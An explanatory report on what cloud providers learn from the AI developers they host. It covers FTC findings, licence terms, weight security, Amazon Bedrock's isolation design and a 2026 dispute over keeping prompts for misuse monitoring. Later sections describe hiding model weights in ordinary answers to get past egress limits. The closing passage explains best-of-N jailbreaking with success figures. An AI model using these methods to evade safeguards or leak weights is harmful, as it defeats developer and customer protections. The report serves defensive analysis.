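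A broader survey suggests that many companies would struggle to secure either arrangement. Palo Alto Networks questioned 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries for its *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that 99% had found ungoverned AI in their organisation in the past year, while only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. In 40% of organisations, someone had copied governed data into such tools. Almost all respondents had at least some confidence in their AI security, yet only 36% could monitor how AI behaved in production.

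AI agents make it harder to investigate a breach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* that the inability to reconstruct an agent's actions was most common in finance, at 46%. One reason is that 53% of engineers record agents' actions under their own identities, so an investigator cannot easily tell a person's work from an agent's.

This vendor survey does not separate hosted models from self-managed ones, but it gives a rough idea of how fast companies repair their own software. Respondents took an average of 18.4 days to deploy a fix after finding a security problem in code. By comparison, Replicate protected its customers within a day, while SAP took almost 16 weeks. Wiz warns that attackers may start exploiting a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as a fix appears in the public code, so a company that takes 18 days to install the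 fix may be too late.

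## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google can learn from the AI labs they host

A cloud provider that hosts an AI developer already runs the machines the developer uses and bills it for them, whereas the researchers who broke into shared AI platforms first had to find a flaw. If the provider has also invested in the developer, its contract may entitle it to technical and financial information. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all in this position, and each builds models that compete with those of the developers it hosts.

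### What the FTC found

The most detailed public evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies handed over their agreements, papers written for senior managers and accounts of how the partners dealt with each other until September 2024. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), also draws on public information up to January 2025.

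FTC staff had to protect trade secrets, so they usually wrote that "at least one" provider had received something, without naming the provider. The study is also more than two years behind the current contracts. But it is based on the companies' internal documents, which are often franker than their public statements.

More than one partnership gave the provider access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to test or sell it. Early in one partnership, the provider's list of possible joint work included "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and most expensive stage of training. At least one provider could obtain the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, a form of distillation that developers commonly forbid.

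At least one partnership also let employees work inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. This kind of transfer is hard to police afterwards, because an engineer who has spent six months making a partner's model run faster will remember how it works after returning to the cloud provider.

The providers also learned about the developers' business. One saw weekly revenue trends and news about customers. At least one knew how many customers used the developer's own service, which it could not have worked out from its cloud bills. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI's computing needs.

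Microsoft, Amazon and Google can also learn about developers they have no partnership with, including small ones. All three sell other companies' models next to their own, on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, so they can see which models customers choose. FTC staff found that at least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and used the comparison to make business decisions.

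Internal documents show why the providers wanted the information. One provider called its partnership a bridge until its own model could compete, and one respondent wrote about the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted and feared, but they do not show that a provider copied anything, and staff did not find that anyone had broken the law. Developers also gained benefits such as discounted computing and chips that suited their models, and at least one sought training data from its provider's own products.

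The study describes no firewall between the staff who handle a developer's secrets and the staff who build the provider's competing models. The closest it comes is one provider's public claim that separate teams negotiated its investment and the developer's cloud spending. FTC staff doubted how separate the two deals were, because several respondents' documents linked them. Even if the teams were separate, that would only have kept two groups of dealmakers apart. An FTC blog post published with the study lists how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams as a question for future work. The FTC did not ask about internal barriers in its orders, so providers may have had some that the study does not mention.

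Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from Section 5, where staff discuss what the partnerships might lead to. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns, though she valued the study's detail. She suggested that future work might examine whether such agreements restrict free speech.

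Their objection matters most for staff's claim in Section 5 that providers could use the information to build competing products. Neither commissioner dissented from Section 4, which contains most of the findings about what the providers received. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after he signed his statement.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work

Microsoft and OpenAI have published more about their arrangement than the other partners have. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, in an interview that FTC staff quote. Microsoft also had the legal right to do so, because it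 held a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property.

Such a licence is the opposite of an information barrier, and in 2025 its breadth led to a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft. That spring OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. Microsoft sells a competing tool, GitHub Copilot, and its licence would have extended to Windsurf's technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have that technology. The purchase collapsed in July, and journalists cited the dispute with Microsoft as one cause. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology.

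The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025 to treat OpenAI's models and products separately from its research, which they defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to the models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to the research would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

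The definition of research includes models that OpenAI builds only for internal use, but excludes model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and technology for data centres. Microsoft kept its rights to everything excluded. Once its research rights expired, it could still run and adapt a model that OpenAI had released. But it would lose its right to information about how OpenAI developed the model, such as how it chose the training data or which experiments had failed, and so would find it harder to build the next one. Its engineers would still remember any methods they had already learned.

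The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel had confirmed AGI, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power. The companies said this limit was far above what leading models then needed. The licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in early 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still applied and that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive. Quartz (2026) relays a report that Microsoft later considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud agreement between them. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the terms that replaced this arrangement and are now in force.

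| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence through 2032 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Research methods | Rights until 2030, or until a panel confirms AGI | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell its models | Azure only for its API, with limited exceptions | Any cloud |

OpenAI can now offer all its products on other clouds, so more providers may handle its models and see how customers use them. Microsoft remains the main cloud partner and, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI.

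It is unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's research methods. The April announcement covers "models and products" and does not explain the status of the October clause on research. Any terms that keep OpenAI's material away from the teams building Microsoft's own models are not public.

### What the operator of a training cluster can see

A licence covers what a developer has agreed to share, but a company that runs the developer's training cluster may be able to learn more, with or without a licence. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 accelerators for 90 days to train a new model.

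The disks hold the training data, the code and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the unfinished weights that the developer saves regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. Anyone who copies the last checkpoint has the model before its release. The logs show which settings the developer changed during training. The developer can encrypt the disks, but on machines without a design like Amazon's Nitro, an administrator may be able to read the weights in memory through the provider's hypervisor.

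During training, the accelerators exchange numbers over the cluster's internal network. Operators often leave this traffic unencrypted to keep it fast, and someone who recorded it could then capture parts of the model's calculations. Even when the traffic is encrypted, its pattern can hint at the model's design. For instance, if every accelerator sends small batches of data to many others at each layer, the model is probably a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts.

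An operator can measure a cluster's power use without access to the data. The chips all calculate at once, then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls with every training step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that these swings can damage the electricity grid. The operator therefore has a good reason to measure them, and the measurements show when a run starts, stalls and ends.

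From there it can estimate the size of the run:

C = n × s × u × t

C is the total number of arithmetic operations, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is the time in seconds. If each of the 50,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that for 90 days, C is about 1.6 × 10^26.

A common rule of thumb connects this figure to the model itself:

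C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a fixed amount of computing. At that ratio, N is about 1.1 trillion. But developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per weight, N falls to about 500 billion. The operator would know roughly how much its rival had invested in the model and when it might appear, but not how good it was.

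Tests could fill that gap, because before a release developers run their model on thousands of questions, including attempts to make it help with cyberattacks or weapons. If they do this on the same cluster, the questions, answers and scores pass through the provider's machines and may stay in its storage. An operator who could read them would learn where the model fails, which the developer may never publish. Even without reading them, the operator might notice a burst of short jobs after a long training run and guess that a release was near.

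Dedicated machines keep other customers off the hardware, but not the provider's administrators. Renting bare metal, meaning physical servers without the provider's hypervisor, removes the provider's easiest way to read memory. The provider still controls the building, the network and the power supply. It usually also controls a small management computer inside each server, which can restart the machine and replace its basic software even when the main system is off.

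In 2020, Microsoft built a supercomputer, in its words, "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". No other customer could use it, but Microsoft helped design it and ran it.

### Which attackers each measure stops

The standard guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the US research institute RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each of which should stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. The first three columns of the table follow RAND. The last column gives examples of measures for a rented cluster, none of which would be enough on its own to reach a level.

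| Level | Attacker | Rough effort | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Strong logins and prompt updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted disks and network links |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, and two people to approve access |
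| 4 | The most capable state hackers, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Encrypted memory and strict limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The same states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks and purpose-built hardware |

RAND's researchers thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Dedicated machines are not a level of their own because they only block one route of attack, through another customer on the same machine.

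A cloud provider does not match any single level of this scale. A dishonest technician resembles the disgruntled employee at level 3, but works for another company, so the developer cannot vet or dismiss them. A provider that decided as a company to steal weights would have thousands of engineers and permanent physical access, more than most level 4 attackers start with. It would also risk lawsuits and losing its cloud business if caught, and developers rely heavily on that deterrent.

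Limits on outgoing data protect a model better against outside attackers than against the operator. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about six months at one megabit a second, which gives the defenders time to notice. Tight limits are practical for a service that sends out only text, because it needs relatively little bandwidth. They are harder to apply to a training run that moves checkpoints between sites. They do little against the operator, who controls the network equipment and could carry the weights out on a drive.

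Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits as part of a stricter security standard. Six months later Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka doubted that it could stop such a team at a company whose data centres held its weights. According to Habryka, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that a revision in May had excluded sophisticated insiders from the promise. If the provider's senior staff count as insiders, the exclusion answers Habryka's charge, but it also means that the promise did not cover some of the people best placed to take the weights.

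An attacker who controls the server that answers customers' questions could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers, so that they leave within the permitted traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed that a second system recompute the answers and flag any that the real model would have been unlikely to give. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this slowed the leak by a factor of more than 200. The attacker must not control the second system, which is a problem if the cloud provider owns both. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor, can also reduce what the operator can read.

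### Anthropic's contracts with its rivals

Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers, which limits what any one of them can see but lets more companies see part of it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts based on Google's own chips, and access to accelerators owned by SpaceX.

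Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the October 2026 prospectus that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion to serve its customers. If the research computing runs largely on these suppliers' machines, most of what Anthropic pays them for is training runs, failed experiments and tests of unreleased models, which is the work it has most reason to hide.

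The SpaceX deal puts Anthropic especially close to a competitor. It gives Anthropic access to both of SpaceX's Colossus clusters until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX was training its model Grok 5 at the second cluster when it filed the prospectus. Two developers can share a site without sharing servers, but the same company may manage the network, the power and the technicians for both.

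Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave if it suspected SpaceX of spying, but SpaceX could also force it to leave. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two to four months of its payments to SpaceX.

Leaving a larger supplier would be harder. Anthropic must pay much of the money it has committed regardless of how much computing it uses, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. It warned investors in its risk factors that it must grow rapidly to meet these commitments. Kahn treats this as a financial problem, but it also weakens Anthropic's protection against misuse of its information. A customer's best response to a supplier that breaks a promise is to leave, and Anthropic has already committed much of its spending for years ahead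 to suppliers that compete with it.

Specialized chips make a developer more dependent on its cloud provider and can also reveal information about its future models. FTC staff point out that a developer would have to rewrite software to move to another kind of chip. A developer that helps design a chip, as Anthropic does with Amazon's Trainium, has to explain what its models will need, for example more memory for longer prompts. The supplier may then know something about the next model years before its release.

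Amazon and Google are also shareholders in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners hold most of the company's non-voting shares. Not having a vote limits their power over the board, but a non-voting shareholder can still have a contractual right to information.

Anthropic has warned investors that suppliers might learn from hosting it, but what it has agreed with them to prevent this is not public. The known terms of its SpaceX deal cover the price, capacity, length and notice period. Less is known about the Amazon and Google deals. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that both appear in the suppliers' own filings only as part of larger totals. It is also not public whether Anthropic's contract with Amazon adds anything, such as a ban on cloud staff joining the team that builds Amazon's models,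 to the standard terms for Nitro.

### The EU's ban on using customers' data to compete

Even where contracts are secret, the law can set minimum protections. The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Article 6(2) forbids gatekeepers from competing with their business users by using non-public data that those businesses or their customers generate or provide when using the platform. The ban includes data that can be inferred from their commercial activity, so it could cover the usage records that show a cloud provider which models are selling. According to the law's preamble, the ban applies to the whole gatekeeper, not only the unit that competes with the business user.

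The ban did not apply to any cloud service until December 2026. The law normally identifies gatekeepers partly by counting users, which suits an app store better than a business selling to companies (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers anyway, and it designated both on December 8, 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

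The Commission found that AWS and Azure had led the market for nearly two decades and that proprietary technology made it hard for customers to leave. It thought large investments in AI were making this worse. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and each risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud.

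That omission matters to Anthropic because the ban will not cover what Google or SpaceX learns from hosting it. The DMA also protects only services offered to businesses established in the EU or to end users there, so the French developer Mistral would have a clearer claim against Amazon than an American developer that trains its models only in the United States.

The article has other gaps. It restricts how a gatekeeper uses data but still lets the gatekeeper collect it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that Amazon based a product decision on Bedrock's sales figures. The article also covers only data from the use of the platform and related services. A revenue report that a developer sends to its investor, or a training method that OpenAI licenses to Microsoft, may fall outside the article because the provider received it under a separate agreement.

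A third investigation, into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing, is still open. Its subjects include one-sided contracts and limits on business users' access to data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission may update the obligations for cloud services depending on what it finds.

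## Amazon Bedrock: hosting a developer's model without letting the developer in

A cloud provider that hosts a rival's model may learn a lot about the rival, but it can also keep the rival from accessing customers' data. Slack, the workplace messaging company, used Amazon in this way in 2023. Amazon now offers a similar arrangement to all its customers through Bedrock.

### Slack's escrow network

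Slack wanted a leading language model to summarise conversations and search old messages. Slack explained in April 2024 that most companies were sending their data straight to a developer's service. Slack could not, because its authorisation to serve US government agencies, FedRAMP Moderate, required customer data to stay inside its "trust boundary", the systems it is responsible for. Slack also wanted to guarantee that no other company could keep the messages or train on them. Running a model on its own machines would have met both requirements, but the developers of the best models rarely give customers the weights.

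Slack called Amazon a "trusted broker". Slack ran Anthropic's models on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, inside an "escrow VPC". A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a part of the provider's network closed to other customers. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable, such as the deposit on a house, for two sides that do not trust each other with it. Amazon held the weights next to Slack's data in a way that kept Anthropic from seeing the messages and Slack from copying the weights.

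Slack later described this as a "strict zero-knowledge environment", but that was true only between Slack and Anthropic. Both had to trust Amazon, whose machines held the messages and the weights.

The escrow network could not stop a model trained on one customer's messages from repeating them to another. Slack therefore left the models unchanged and put the messages needed for each task into the prompt, using only messages the person asking could already read.

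The arrangement was also hard to run. New servers took too long to start, Nvidia's best chips were often unavailable, and Slack paid for idle machines to cope with peaks in demand. Anthropic's newer models reached Bedrock weeks or months before they reached SageMaker. In mid-2024, once Bedrock had the same government authorisation, Slack moved there and let Amazon manage the servers. By early 2026 Slack had added models on Google Cloud, partly to keep its AI features running during an Amazon outage. This improved reliability but meant that a second cloud company also handled its customers' messages.

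### How Bedrock keeps the developer out

Bedrock's barrier relies on AWS accounts. An account holds a set of machines, files and permissions, and someone without permissions in it can't see its contents. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "model deployment account" for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area). The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers can't enter them.

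The developer delivers its model to AWS. Bedrock then makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in the deployment account, including the programs that run the model and those that train it further. The copy in Ireland answers prompts there, and Anthropic cannot access the prompts or Bedrock's logs. If a customer adapts a model with its own data, Amazon makes a private copy for that customer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*.

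An Anthropic engineer would have no way to log in and read a bank's contract. But Amazon sets the permissions, and it has relaxed this rule once. In June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon has since dropped that condition.

The accounts separate developers from customers but not customers from one another. Everyone who uses Claude on Bedrock in Ireland depends on the same Anthropic deployment account, so Bedrock's software has to keep a bank's prompts away from a hospital's. The flaws researchers found at Replicate and SAP were in shared systems of this general kind.

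### One prompt, from the bank to the answer

Suppose a bank in Dublin asks Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock to summarise a contract. The bank's software assembles the prompt and attaches proof of the bank's identity. At this point the bank's administrators can read everything, and so can any outside company that supplies the software.

The software then encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, so that someone tapping the line can't read it. It sends the encrypted prompt to a Bedrock endpoint, the network address that accepts requests. The bank can use a private connection called PrivateLink to avoid the public internet. In February, AWS (2026) extended PrivateLink to the endpoint for Mantle, Bedrock's newer system for running models.

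The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches Mantle, where Bedrock's software must decrypt it. Amazon says none of its staff can read it there. The bank can use a global endpoint, which can send the contract to be decrypted in any region with spare capacity, or pay 10% more for an endpoint that keeps it in Ireland, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

Next, the model reads the prompt and writes the summary. Anthropic made the software that processes the decrypted contract, so Amazon has to make sure that the software cannot send anything back to Anthropic. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that calls to a model stay within AWS's network.

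Automated filters may also check the prompt and the answer for misuse. Amazon does not keep prompts or answers for Opus 4.8. For some newer models, it keeps prompts for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any that a filter flags.

The summary returns to the bank over the encrypted connection. If the bank logs the full text, any employee who can open the logs can read the contract, including people not working on the deal. Anthropic recommends keeping activity logs for at least 30 days to investigate problems, so the logs are a likely place for a leak. Amazon also advises customers not to put confidential information in names or tags, because this text may appear in billing or diagnostic logs. A project labelled with the name of a takeover target could reveal the deal even if nobody read the contract.

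### What Mantle takes away from Amazon's staff

Amazon limits staff access to most of its systems but does not rule it out. Under AWS's published general rules, employees can reach only the systems their task requires, and only for as long as they need them. The company logs what they do and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. An engineer fixing a fault might still get permission to open a system that holds customers' data.

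Mantle follows a stricter principle, zero operator access, which means that the provider's staff have no technical means of reading what customers process. Anthony Liguori, the engineer who leads Mantle, described the design in December 2025 in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Amazon left out the usual ways for a person to log in to a server:

- Secure Shell (SSH), the standard tool for controlling a remote machine
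- Session Manager, Amazon's own equivalent
- serial consoles, the direct text connections that engineers use when a machine's network has failed

Staff manage the servers through automated tools and restricted commands. Mantle rejects any software update without a valid signature, so an engineer cannot secretly install a program that copies prompts.

Amazon already had its Nitro servers, which prevent its staff from logging in to the physical machine beneath a customer's virtual one. But whoever rents a virtual machine can normally log in to it, and on Bedrock the renter is in effect Amazon's own Bedrock team, so Nitro alone does not keep that team out. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats access by the cloud provider's staff and access by the customer's staff as separate problems, and advises customers with very sensitive data to lock out their own administrators too. Mantle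 applies the same idea to the Bedrock team.

It also uses attestation, a signed statement of what software a machine is running. When the software is built, a program calculates a short fingerprint of it, which changes if even one character of the software changes. When the server starts, a security component called NitroTPM measures the software that has loaded and signs the resulting fingerprint. Another system can compare the two fingerprints and withhold data from the server if they differ.

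### What an outsider can check

In September 2025 AWS made this kind of attestation available to anyone who rents its servers, so a bank can test the mechanism on servers it rents (AWS, 2025). But Liguori describes no way for the bank to obtain the signed statement from the Mantle server that handles its prompt. Even with the statement, the bank would have to know what the approved software does, because the fingerprint would still match if that software secretly kept copies of the prompt.

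Amazon hired the British security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of Nitro, the layer below Mantle (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). In the passage AWS quotes, the firm found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" Amazon's security claims, "as a matter of design". The finding is useful evidence against a hidden login for data-centre staff, but weaker evidence about Mantle, because the review came about three years before Liguori's account and did not cover the controls on the Bedrock team. NCC Group also reviewed Amazon's managed Kubernetes service in 2025 (NCC Group, 2025, *Public Report*), but no comparable review of Mantle is public.

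Amazon has also produced a mathematical proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a newer part of Nitro that keeps virtual machines apart. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) reports 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that information cannot pass between virtual machines without authorisation. This is much stronger evidence than a design review, but it concerns whether one tenant can spy on another, not the bank's question about Bedrock's engineers.

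Amazon's wording leaves some doubt about how much of Bedrock the strict design covers. Its general page on staff access lists five services as examples of zero operator access, and Bedrock is not among them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies the term to all of Bedrock, "subject to" exceptions for detecting misuse. Anthropic uses "zero operator access" to mean that Anthropic's staff have no access, which is a separate promise.

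Liguori describes Mantle, which has its own endpoint, but Bedrock's older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, is still in use. AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* recommends the older endpoint for new applications, and Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are available only there. A bank using Fable 5.2 can rely on Amazon's general statement about Bedrock, but it has no account of how Amazon enforces that statement as detailed as Liguori's account of Mantle.

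### The developer's side of the bargain

Bedrock protects the bank's prompts by keeping Anthropic out of the deployment account. But Anthropic has to give its weights and software to Amazon, which competes with it and owns part of it. Without access to the account, Anthropic cannot check the logs for signs that someone has copied the weights.

Amazon says its designs also protect developers. In 2024 it set a goal of isolating AI data, including model weights, from the infrastructure's operators (AWSInsider, 2024). Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights".

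If Mantle works as Liguori describes, a dishonest Amazon engineer would struggle to steal the weights. The design restrains Amazon as a company much less, because Amazon writes the software, approves the updates and owns the account. Liguori mentions no way for a developer to withhold the key to its weights until the developer has checked a server's attestation. If there is none, Anthropic depends on its contract and on the risk of getting caught to deter Amazon.

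### Claude on Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS

Since May 11, 2026, Amazon's customers have had a second way to buy Claude, the Claude Platform on AWS, which gives them Anthropic's own service through their Amazon accounts. AWS (2026) stated at the launch that Anthropic operates the service and processes customers' data outside Amazon's security boundary. Amazon checks customers' identities and bills them.

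At first, Anthropic could run the Claude Platform's model outside Amazon's infrastructure. For workspaces created since September 18, 2026, it handles requests and stores data on that infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. The bank's contract might therefore go to the same group of data centres with either service. Amazon would run the server on Bedrock, and Anthropic could not enter it, whereas on the Claude Platform Anthropic runs the server and handles the contract under its own terms.

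On the Claude Platform, Anthropic becomes a customer that rents the machines. If they are Nitro servers, Amazon's promise that its staff cannot log in protects Anthropic's weights. Anthropic also controls the software that runs on the machines, which gives it control over its weights but removes the barrier that kept it away from the bank's data.

Customers may accept this because Bedrock has fewer features. Claude on Bedrock's Mantle endpoint cannot search the web, run code on the provider's servers, or support Anthropic's ready-made agents. New features arrive on Amazon's schedule, while the Claude Platform usually gets them the day Anthropic releases them. The bank can ask Anthropic for zero data retention and use an encryption key from its own Amazon account. Even so, Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock in its documentation if they need Amazon to be the only company processing their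 data, or if they must meet certain US government security standards.

### Who runs the models at Google and Microsoft

The other two large clouds also sell Claude, but the company that bills the customer does not always operate the service. The table shows which company operates each main service and processes its prompts.

| Service | Operator | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's cloud |
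| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's cloud; possibly elsewhere for older workspaces |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google's cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud |

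Google's arrangement is the closest to Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google runs Claude on its Agent Platform and sets the rules for handling data. Google Cloud also offers a version that Anthropic manages, so a customer has to check which one it is using. Google Cloud applies Anthropic's commercial terms even to the Google-managed version, so Anthropic remains part of the contract. A bank that wants its data to stay in one region has fewer models to choose from, because Google's single-region endpoints offer only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models.

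Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, works differently from Bedrock. Claude became generally available there in June 2026. Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Customers can choose whether the model runs on Azure or on Anthropic's infrastructure, but Anthropic operates it in both cases. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

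With the Azure version, the text Anthropic retains stays on Microsoft's machines, including anything its safety filters have flagged for its staff to review. Azure hosting thus differs from Bedrock in who can read a bank's flagged prompts. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the filters' scores, identifiers and usage records go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. In April 2026, a customer on Microsoft's help forum quoted an Anthropic page whose assurance that Anthropic received no conversation data covered only Amazon's and Google's services (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*).

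Microsoft offers something like Bedrock for other models. It runs OpenAI's models itself on Azure. It also hosts models from a range of developers, acting as the data processor and not sharing prompts with the developers.

Some European customers object to the way Microsoft sells Claude. Gregor Beuster, an engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), expected Anthropic's role to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and thought OpenAI's models on Azure were "much easier to get approved". InfoQ points out that the US CLOUD Act applies to Anthropic. The Act also applies to Microsoft, so switching to an OpenAI model on Azure would not remove that risk.

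The objection about location is stronger. Azure customers can keep prompts to OpenAI's models within a European data zone, but Foundry offers Claude only with global processing or, for the Azure version, a US data zone. A German bank could send a contract to a Foundry address in Sweden and still have a server in the United States process it.

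## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for safety monitoring

Amazon Bedrock prevents Anthropic from seeing customers' prompts, and under zero data retention (ZDR) nobody stores them. Both protections make it harder to notice someone using a model to plan a cyberattack. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that everything customers sent to its most capable models be stored for 30 days. This drew objections from companies that had chosen a service because it stored nothing. OpenAI and then Anthropic proposed a compromise in which customers can store the text themselves while automated systems search it for misuse.

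### Why developers want stored prompts

Software can check a prompt for misuse without storing it. Classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful requests, score each prompt and answer as they pass through the server, which then discards the text. This works when a single request reveals the misuse, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent.

It works less well against someone who keeps trying. The first example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page that set out the rule, is best-of-N jailbreaking. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is

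P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but trying many versions of a request works. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues, who named the method, got GPT-4o to comply with 89% of the harmful requests they tried, using up to 10,000 versions of each.

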